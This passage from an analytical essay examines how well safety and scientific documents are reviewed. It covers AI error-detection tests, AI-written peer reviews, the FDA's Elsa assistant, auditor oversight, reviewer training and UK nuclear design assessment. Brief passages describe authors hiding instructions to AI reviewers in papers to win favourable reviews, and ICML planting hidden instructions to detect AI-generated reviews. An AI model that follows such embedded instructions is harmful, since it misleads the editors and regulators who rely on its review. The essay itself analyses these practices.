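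Zubeldia and colleagues provide the most useful results because they measured both missed errors and false alarms, by planting errors in 30 recent papers and also running the tools on clean copies. When they asked only for a referee's report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Because these rates differ so much, an outsider learns very little from hearing only that "an AI tool checked the document".

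Detailed instructions raised Claude's detection rate to 53.3% and Gemini's to 37.3%, but barely helped GPT-5.5. The researchers' own tool, Skepthical, reached 70.6%, and GPT-5.5 reached 68.9% with a shorter version of the instructions. AI models judged most of the results, and a human checked the detection scores for only one paper, so small differences between tools mean little.

Access to the papers an author cited helped only when a tool retrieved them. Claude Code, an AI agent, could download them but never did, and it found 26.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, which has to retrieve them, found 46.7%. Skepthical had no such advantage in machine learning, perhaps because the models already knew the literature.

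### The cost of checking the output

False alarms were uncommon overall but concentrated in certain kinds of objection. Across the leading systems, 30% of the mathematical objections to clean astrophysics papers were false, as were 67% of those to machine learning papers. Someone who can't follow the mathematics would have trouble telling the valid objections from the false ones.

False alarms also become a bigger problem when faults are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for invented citations, treats 2% as a realistic rate of such citations. Suppose a document has 1,000 citations, 20 of them invented. A tool that catches 90% of the invented ones and wrongly flags 10% of the real ones will produce 116 warnings, of which 98 (84%) are false. After investigating several false warnings, a reviewer may check later ones less carefully.

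Even correct comments take time to check. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors but made 512 comments on ten papers, and nobody established how many of the other comments were right. At five minutes each, checking the comments on one paper would take more than four hours, over twice as long as *BMJ* reviewers spent on a whole review. Running the model cost about 30 cents a paper, far less than the reviewer's time would.

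Combining tools finds more faults but adds to this work. All the systems in Litvak's test together caught 93 of the 100 errors, but those in his main comparison made more than 3,600 comments in total, many presumably duplicates.

Limiting the number of comments may improve reviews. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper. GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct less often than those of each paper's best human reviewer (86.2% vs. 92.3%), but a larger share were correct, important and well supported (60.0% vs. 48.2%). The human reviewers had no limit, so minor points may have lowered their average.

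Kim and colleagues concluded that AI should complement human reviewers rather than replace them. Three AI reviewers together raised fewer than half of the criticisms humans had made, and AI reviewers repeated one another far more often than humans did. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human had raised, and most of these were correct.

### Faults of omission

In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, he had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that some might have gone unreported.

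This weakness matters for safety documents because Frances Kelsey and the two careful ethics boards all objected to missing evidence. A tool might well notice a gap as large as the one on blowouts in BP's spill plan, particularly if it had a list of what the plan should contain, but subtler gaps would be harder to notice. A tool that sees only the document also can't tell when the system it describes has changed, as MCAS did.

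### Reviews that no human wrote

Some reviewers have had AI write their entire reviews. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that a researcher who had submitted a paper to ICLR 2026 suspected that AI had written some of the reviews he received and asked for help on social media. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, then examined all the conference's reviews. It classified 15,899 of them (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

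Pangram's detector uses an AI model to sort text into categories from fully human to fully AI-generated. To estimate its error rate, the company ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It classified none as fully AI-generated and about one in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI. If the error rate was similar for the 2026 reviews, misclassified reviews written entirely by humans could not explain a figure near 21%.

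Human reviews that AI has polished are harder to classify. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports an independent test in which Pangram flagged none of the original summaries of scientific papers from 2013 to 2015, but 64% of them after light AI editing. It also reports that detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI rewrites once software had made them sound more human. The test didn't cover reviews, but it suggests that the 21% could include some reviews with human criticisms and leave out others that AI wrote entirely.

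The study of *Nature* papers suggests that an AI-written review may still contain good criticisms, but an editor could mistake it for an independent expert's opinion. If each paper had four reviews and the AI-written ones were spread at random, about 20% of papers would have at least two AI-written reviews. When those reviews agree, the editor may be getting much the same opinion twice. Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers to get more favourable reviews, and a company could try this with a safety document.

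### Rules and a trap for reviewers

ICLR (2025) requires reviewers to disclose their use of AI and holds them responsible for what it produces. In 2023, NIH barred its grant reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, mainly to protect confidential information.

For 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) adopted one review policy that banned AI and another that allowed limited use. One of the conference's senior reviewers, leimao, writes in the blog post *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* that even the permissive policy didn't let reviewers ask AI for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The organisers hid an instruction in each paper for AI models to include particular phrases in a review, and people checked any review that contained them.

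ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 398 reviewers broke rules on LLM use that they had explicitly accepted. The conference rejected 497 papers linked to those reviewers, about 2% of all submissions. It detected violations by odd phrases in the AI's answer, which would mostly catch reviewers who gave an AI the whole paper and submitted its answer without noticing them. The true number of violations was therefore probably higher.

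Another conference, AAAI, used AI openly. Kim and colleagues report that it ran an AI reviewer on all 22,977 submissions to its main programme in 2026. Human reviewers still assessed the papers, and everyone could tell which review came from the AI.

### Elsa at the FDA

The FDA launched its AI assistant, Elsa, on 2 June 2025 after a trial with scientific reviewers (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA launches agency-wide AI tool ‘Elsa’ ahead of schedule*). Elsa helps staff read, write and summarise. The agency said it was already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans, shorten scientific evaluations and choose which sites to inspect first.

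In July, CNN reported that Elsa had invented studies. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* relays accounts from three current or former employees that it had also misrepresented real research. One said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." The FDA's head of AI conceded that Elsa could make things up, according to Futurism. The health department replied that CNN had taken the agency's information out of context and relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version.

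These anonymous accounts show that errors happened, but not how often. They also concern an early version of Elsa, and the FDA has since introduced Elsa 4.0. The agency's claims of faster reviews are no better evidence of thoroughness, because a reviewer can save time by automating routine work or by reading less. To find out which, the FDA could compare how many planted faults its reviewers catch with and without Elsa.

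### When the reviewer trusts the tool

The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) points out that FDA reviewers remain responsible for verifying what Elsa produces. But automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, makes that verification unreliable. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists suggested mammogram ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The radiologists, including the very experienced ones, did much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

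The ICLR reviewers adopted only 17.7% of the AI's suggestions, but they were editing their own opinions and could ignore a suggestion without effort. An official with a deadline and a convincing AI summary of a 500-page file has more reason to trust the AI.

Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 30% of visible errors and 30% of omissions, while a tool catches 70% of visible errors but only 10% of omissions. If the reviewer reads the document as carefully as before and then checks the tool's list, they will catch 79% of the visible errors and 37% of the omissions, assuming their misses are independent of the tool's. If they read only the tool's list, they will catch 70% of the visible errors but only 10% of the omissions, a third as many as they would catch without the tool. The planted-error tests can't show which kind of reviewer is more common, because the tools were tested without reviewers.

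## Which arrangements make reviewers more thorough?

A reviewer who uses an AI tool may still read the whole document or may only check the tool's list, and whoever commissioned the review usually can't tell which. Most other ways of improving review also change reviewers' duties without showing whether reviewers carry them out. Random assignment and back-checks made pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful, but the evidence for other arrangements is weaker.

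### Inspecting the auditors

Listed companies in the United States choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect those firms. According to *PCAOB international inspections*, the board inspects every registered firm, including foreign firms that audit companies traded on US markets, either every year or every three years.

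*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) used investors' reactions to test whether the inspections made accounts more credible. Suppose a company reports profits 10 million above expectations. If investors think real performance explains half the variation in such surprises, and error or manipulation the rest, they should raise their estimate of the company's true profits by 5 million. If inspections convince them that real performance explains 80%, they should raise their estimate by 8 million, and the share price should rise more.

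The new oversight reached companies at different times, depending on when their financial years ended and when inspectors got to their auditors, so the researchers could compare companies already affected with those not yet affected. Investors responded more strongly to earnings news once oversight began, and trading in response to annual reports also increased. A general recovery of trust after Enron can't easily explain these increases, because it would have affected both groups.

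However, the study measured what investors believed, not how many errors auditors missed. Investors' beliefs are some evidence, because they lose money when they trust bad accounts, but the mere existence of an inspector may have reassured them. The Gujarat back-checks are stronger evidence because they showed directly that auditors' readings had become more accurate.

Checking a sample of reviews can take fairly little extra time. If an agency spends 20 days on each of 100 reviews and then has someone redo five of them from scratch, the total time rises by 5%. A second reviewer for every document would double it. Reviewers have a reason to be careful with all 100 as long as they don't know which five the agency will check and a bad result has serious consequences.

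When inspectors read only the reviewer's file, inspection becomes a paperwork exercise, and reviewers can protect themselves by spending more time recording their work and less time doing it. Many of the problems the FDA found at ethics boards concerned minutes and written procedures, which a board could fix without reading trial plans more closely. To avoid rewarding paperwork alone, an inspector has to check the evidence the reviewer was supposed to examine.

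### Having to justify a judgement

People who expect an inspection know that they may have to explain their decisions. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large body of psychological research on how this expectation affects judgement, including when it reduces bias, has no effect or increases bias. Lerner and Tetlock (2003) later proposed a framework for predicting which of these will happen. Because the effect varies, "make reviewers more accountable" is too vague to be useful advice.

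Hall (2015) lists studies that link accountability to worse results, including more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed evaluations of employees. An experiment reported in *Do the Right Thing* suggests one reason. Advertising staff from several agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Those who had to answer for their choices sometimes emphasised what would be acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

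A safety reviewer could easily do the same. Someone who has to present their findings to the executive in charge of a product's release knows which findings will cause trouble, and may put extra effort into defending a mild conclusion. If they instead have to explain themselves to experts whose opinion they don't know, the best preparation is to have good reasons. It probably also helps to tell reviewers before they start that they will face such experts, because people who have already made up their minds tend to look for justifications.

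An agency must also decide whether to judge reviewers by their methods or their results. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that favour judging methods, but points out blind spots in that research. Judging safety reviewers by accidents is hardly practical, since a faulty system may run for decades without one. But judging them by their methods can reward them for following a procedure whether or not it finds anything. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, commissioned by the British prime minister, Fingleton (2025) complains that people in the nuclear sector can excuse poor outcomes by pointing to "excellent" process adherence.

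Counting how many planted faults reviewers find would avoid both problems. But reviewers might learn to recognise these faults and concentrate on them, so the agency would have to keep changing them and base some on faults that real reviews had missed.

### Training

Inspection and accountability can help by making reviewers try harder, but only if those reviewers know what to look for. Training has done poorly in trials as a remedy for reviewers who don't.

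The best-known trial of reviewer training was run at the *BMJ* by Schroter and others and published in 2004. According to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, reviewers who received a self-taught package found more errors and recommended rejection more often, but those who attended a workshop did not improve. The benefit of the package did not appear to last. A regulator that trains its staff only when they join should therefore not expect the training to make their reviews much more thorough.

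*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines that trial with three others (616 reviewers in total) and finds that training had no effect on the quality of their reports. Checklists had no effect either. The four trials gave inconsistent results, and the loss of participants may have biased all of them, so the analysis doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

The combined analysis includes a comparison of mentoring at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, so its disappointing result isn't only about brief courses. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, tested this more demanding kind of training at the journal. Over four years, they randomly assigned new reviewers to receive either written materials alone or the same materials and an experienced mentor, with whom they discussed each of their first three reviews.

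Training can make reviewers more consistent without making them more careful, because reviewers who agree may still have missed the same fault. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* also describes a trial in which grant reviewers took a brief course meant to bring their scores closer together. They scored summaries instead of full proposals.

Finding out which reviewers are already good at the job may be more effective. *Peer Review* cites a 2007 study in which no identifiable type of training or experience predicted how well journal reviewers performed, and which suggested that journals rate reviews routinely. Suppose half of an agency's reviewers catch 20% of faults and the other half catch 40%. In a test with 27 planted faults, the weaker reviewers would find about five on average and the better ones about 11, so the test would mostly tell them apart. Giving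 the most dangerous documents to the better half would raise the detection rate for those documents from 30% to 40%, with no extra reading time.

Good reviewers are scarce, however, and a test with planted faults measures only the skills its designer thought of. A reviewer who excels at finding statistical errors may know nothing about how airline pilots react to alarms.

### Signed and published reviews

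Reviewers might also take more care if other people could see their names. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a survey of research on openness, reports that signing reviews generally either improves their quality or makes no difference. A randomised trial by van Rooyen and colleagues at a medical journal found no significant difference in quality, and a similar trial elsewhere had the same result. A trial by Walsh and colleagues at a psychiatry journal found that signed reviews were significantly better.

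Signed reviews were also 15% longer on average at a publisher that let reviewers choose whether to sign. This is weak evidence, because reviewers who had written a long and careful review may have been more willing to sign it. The planted-fault experiment at the *BMJ* is better evidence about thoroughness, and reviewers there who had to sign found no more weaknesses than the others.

Signing may also have drawbacks. A theoretical model in the same survey predicts worse reviews where reviewers compete with one another and care a lot about status, though its creators called such results highly hypothetical. The worry is reasonable in a small field such as AI safety, where a reviewer may later want a job, a contract or access from the company they are criticising. The reviewing organisation could sign the review without identifying which staff member raised each objection.

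These trials tested signing more than publication. Publishing a safety review is worthwhile even if it doesn't make the reviewer read more carefully, because it lets other experts look for what the reviewer missed. But a regulator can publish a long, reassuring review without helping those experts, who would get more use from a list of unresolved problems.

### Five years on one reactor

British nuclear regulators publish such a list as part of the generic design assessment, in which they examine a reactor design before anyone builds it at a particular site. Regulators created the process in 2007, after the government asked them to find ways to reduce the risks of new reactor projects (Atkin, 2025, *World first as GE Vernova completes Step 2 generic design assessment*). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examines safety and security, and the Environment Agency examines environmental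 impact.

The first design to complete the process was the EPR, a reactor from the companies EDF and AREVA. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)'s *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment of the Electricité de France* (2012), the assessment began in July 2007 and had four steps, each more detailed than the last. By December 2011 ONR was largely satisfied, but it gave only an interim acceptance and published 31 issues that the companies still had to resolve. Nobody could begin building the safety-related parts around the reactor until the companies had done so.

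The companies had to write a plan for resolving each issue, and ONR published the plans too. Before ONR closed an issue, its staff had to confirm in writing that the companies had sent everything they had promised, that somebody had reviewed it and that the response was adequate. A separate panel inside ONR then challenged that judgement and decided whether to close the issue. The panel closed the last issue on 7 December 2012, and ONR accepted the design six days later, nearly five and a half years after the review began.

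| | Whole assessment | Final phase, on the 31 issues |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of ONR's work | About £32 million | About £7.5 million |
| Documents from the companies | Over 4,000 | About 450 |
| Formal technical questions | Over 1,630 | 165 |
| Design changes | 82 | 54 |

The final phase accounted for about a quarter of the cost and a tenth of the questions, but two-thirds of the design changes. The companies had to resolve a published list of problems before final acceptance, which may have motivated them to make changes. But the earlier steps had found those problems, and the companies developed some of the changes from ideas they had already offered, so the final phase was only partly responsible.

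### The pipe that might break

In one of the 31 issues, a reviewer's question led to a change in the reactor. The EPR generally has four separate sets of safety equipment, each able to shut the reactor down safely and keep it cool. A burst pipe is much more dangerous if the water can spread from one set to another. ONR noticed that the companies' claims about flooding inside the buildings did not match the possible sources of water.

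The companies produced a better analysis, but they assumed that certain pipes more than 50 millimetres wide would leak rather than break completely. ONR did not accept this assumption. When the companies repeated the analysis assuming complete breaks, they found several systems whose failure could flood more than one set of safety equipment.

They proposed three changes to the design. The first would replace seven hand-operated valves in the fire-fighting system with motorised ones, add four more and make the water shut off automatically. The second would add flood detectors to a cooling water system so that operators would have time to act. The third would fit a motorised valve to another water supply.

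This danger was not in the original document, because the companies had not yet done the calculation that revealed it. To uncover it, the reviewer had to know enough about pipes to doubt the assumption and have enough power to make the companies test it. Boeing's assumption about how quickly pilots would react to MCAS needed a similar challenge.

ONR refused to accept promises of later evidence on another issue. It had asked for proof that hazards such as flooding and flying debris would not disable several sets of safety equipment at once. The companies said some of this work would have to wait for the detailed design of a particular site. ONR asked for the equivalent studies from Flamanville 3, another EPR project. Those were unfinished, so ONR kept the issue open until it had seen them.

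The total of 82 changes exaggerates the effect of the review. The companies had identified 12 of the changes earlier, five followed a review of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, and some others came from experience with EPR projects elsewhere. ONR was also describing its own work and had a reason to present it well. The flooding example is more persuasive than the total because it shows how a particular objection led to particular valves.

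### What the assessment cost

EDF and AREVA paid the full £32 million, or roughly £8,000 for each document. ONR still examined only a planned sample of the companies' claims, arguments and evidence, concentrating on the systems that shut down and cool the reactor and contain radioactivity. Few products are important enough, or stay unchanged long enough, to justify a review on this scale.

Formal rejections are also rare, as they were at the ethics boards. According to Nuclear Engineering International, three other designs entered the process in 2007. Two dropped out early, and the third stopped after interim acceptance because it had no customer. A count of final decisions would show one acceptance and no refusals, but it would miss the considerable changes that the review made to the accepted design.

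ONR's published list for the EPR left out its "regulatory observations", another kind of concern that it raised during the assessment. ONR later decided to publish these observations for the next design, along with the company's plans for dealing with them. Before publishing any document, its staff have to check it for commercial secrets and security details, which takes up some of the time available for review.

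Fingleton thinks British nuclear regulation as a whole has become far too burdensome. He calls the UK the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and argues that regulators often demand precautions out of proportion to the risk. He also wants safety cases to become documents that operators use, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval". Haddon-Cave made much the same complaint about the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft. The UK government accepted Fingleton's diagnosis in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026).

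His criticism covers planning, environmental rules and defence as well as reactor design, and the government had asked him to find ways of building faster. He also says the industry has an excellent safety record. The flooding example shows that design assessment was substantive, but it doesn't show that all 82 changes were worth making. Judging that requires knowing what each change cost to build and how much it reduced the chance of an accident, and the summary doesn't include either.

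The regulators now want to finish design assessments in two years, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* (2026). For comparison, ONR expected its assessment of a small Rolls-Royce reactor to take 57 months, ending in December 2026. The regulators plan to rely more on the judgements of trusted foreign regulators and to issue new guidance in spring 2027. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026) reports that the government told them in September to start on an X-energy reactor, whose assessment could be an early test of the faster approach.

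Relying on a foreign regulator avoids repeating sound work, but it also lets one regulator's mistake spread to others. ONR could reduce this danger by independently testing a few important assumptions in each foreign assessment. If it had had time to test only one assumption in the EPR's flooding analysis, the one about broken pipes would have been a good choice.

Since 2019, companies have also been able to end the process after two steps, before the most detailed work. GE Vernova Hitachi was the first to do so successfully, with its BWRX-300 reactor. This option gives a developer early warning of serious problems at a lower cost, but customers or politicians may mistake a statement at the end of the second step for final acceptance.

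### Reading fewer documents properly

A regulator that doesn't have time for a long review of every document could still review a few at length. Suppose it has 400 days of reviewers' time for 100 documents, of which 10 are seriously flawed. If it spends four days on each document and catches 40% of the flawed ones, it finds four.

Instead, the regulator could spend 16 days on each of 20 documents and one day on each of the other 80, which also takes 400 days. Suppose that 16 days are enough to catch 80% of flawed documents and one day catches 15%. If the regulator sorts the documents well, and eight of the 10 flawed ones are among the 20, it catches 6.4 of those eight and 0.3 of the other two, or 6.7 in total. If it sorts no better than chance, only two of the flawed documents are among the 20 on average, and it catches 2.8.

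| Flawed documents among the 20 that get a long review | Flawed documents caught |
|---|---|
| 2 (no better than chance) | 2.8 |
| 4 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 6.7 |
| 10 (perfect sorting) | 8.0 |

The regulator breaks even when the 20 contain just under four of the 10 flawed documents, so its sorting has to be about twice as good as chance. This threshold depends on how many more flawed documents the extra days catch. If 16 days caught only 60% of flawed documents, the 20 would have to contain between five and six of the 10 for the regulator to do as well as it would by treating every document alike.

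The regulator could use the first day's reading to decide which documents need a longer review. It could spend one day on each of the 100 documents and then 15 more on each of the 20 that looked worst, which again adds up to 400 days. Reviewers might use part of the first day to write their own list of dangers and compare it with the author's, or have an AI tool look for obvious errors. British reactor assessments work similarly. Each step goes into more detail, and weak or unwanted designs can drop out before the expensive steps.

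Sorting should account for the possible harm as well as the chance of a fault. Suppose one document has a 20% chance of containing a fault that would cost 10 million, and another has a 2% chance of containing one that would cost a billion. The expected loss is 2 million for the first and 20 million for the second, so the second should get the longer review even though it is much more likely to be sound.

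Authors may learn how to get a short review. If a regulator gives long reviews to companies that admit many uncertainties, companies will admit fewer. Reviewers may also come to treat the one-day reviews of the 80 documents as a formality.

### Drawing lots

Research funders have gone further and stopped ranking some of their applications. In 2022 the British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, began awarding its small grants partly by lottery. Its fellows decide which applications are good enough, and the Academy draws the winners at random from those. New Zealand's Health Research Council has run a lottery since 2013, according to slides from the Research on Research Institute.

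The argument for lotteries is strongest where scores barely predict productivity, as among the best-rated fifth of NIH grants. In 100 pairs of those grants, choosing by score would identify the more productive one about 54 times, and a coin toss would do so 50 times. Four more correct choices hardly justify hundreds of hours of reading. Stafford (2025), in *Randomisation in funding allocation*, quotes the argument for lotteries that chance already plays a big part in who gets funded, so funders may as well admit it.

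But about 60% of the Academy's applications pass the first stage, a much larger group than the best-rated fifth. The best of them may be clearly better than the ones that barely passed, and a lottery does not account for that difference. The loss from an occasional poor choice is small when grants are no more than £10,000, but a lottery would be harder to defend for a grant of several million.

It is also unclear how much work the lottery has saved. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) says the trial reduced the burden on reviewers but gives no figures for their hours. Applications rose by about 70%, so reviewers' total workload fell only if they cut the average time spent on each application by more than 41%. In the 2025–26 round, the British Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications, a success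 rate of 19%. If 60% of those applications passed the first stage, the ones that passed each had about a one in three chance in the draw.

The increase in applications may still be welcome if good researchers had assumed they had no chance. Thomas, Barnett and Emond, one of whom works for the Academy, found in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy* that the rise was especially large among Asian and British Asian applicants. A lottery could also make fellows careless at the first stage, because they can pass an application they are unsure about and leave the decision to chance.

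Random selection is useful for deciding which documents get a long review, because authors can't learn to avoid it. It shouldn't be used to decide whether a reactor or an AI model is safe, because a safety regulator has no quota and can judge each document on its merits.

In the example with 100 documents, the regulator could choose 15 of the 20 long reviews by judgement and draw the other five at random. Suppose the 15 contain seven of the flawed documents. The five random picks would include another 0.2 flawed documents on average, and the regulator would catch about 6.2 in total instead of 6.7. But every author would face at least a 6% chance of a long review, and the regulator would find out whether its sorting worked. If a fifth of the documents in the short pile were flawed, the first 20 random reviews would have a 99% chance of including at least one flawed document and a 97% chance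 of catching at least one, because a long review catches only 80% of them.
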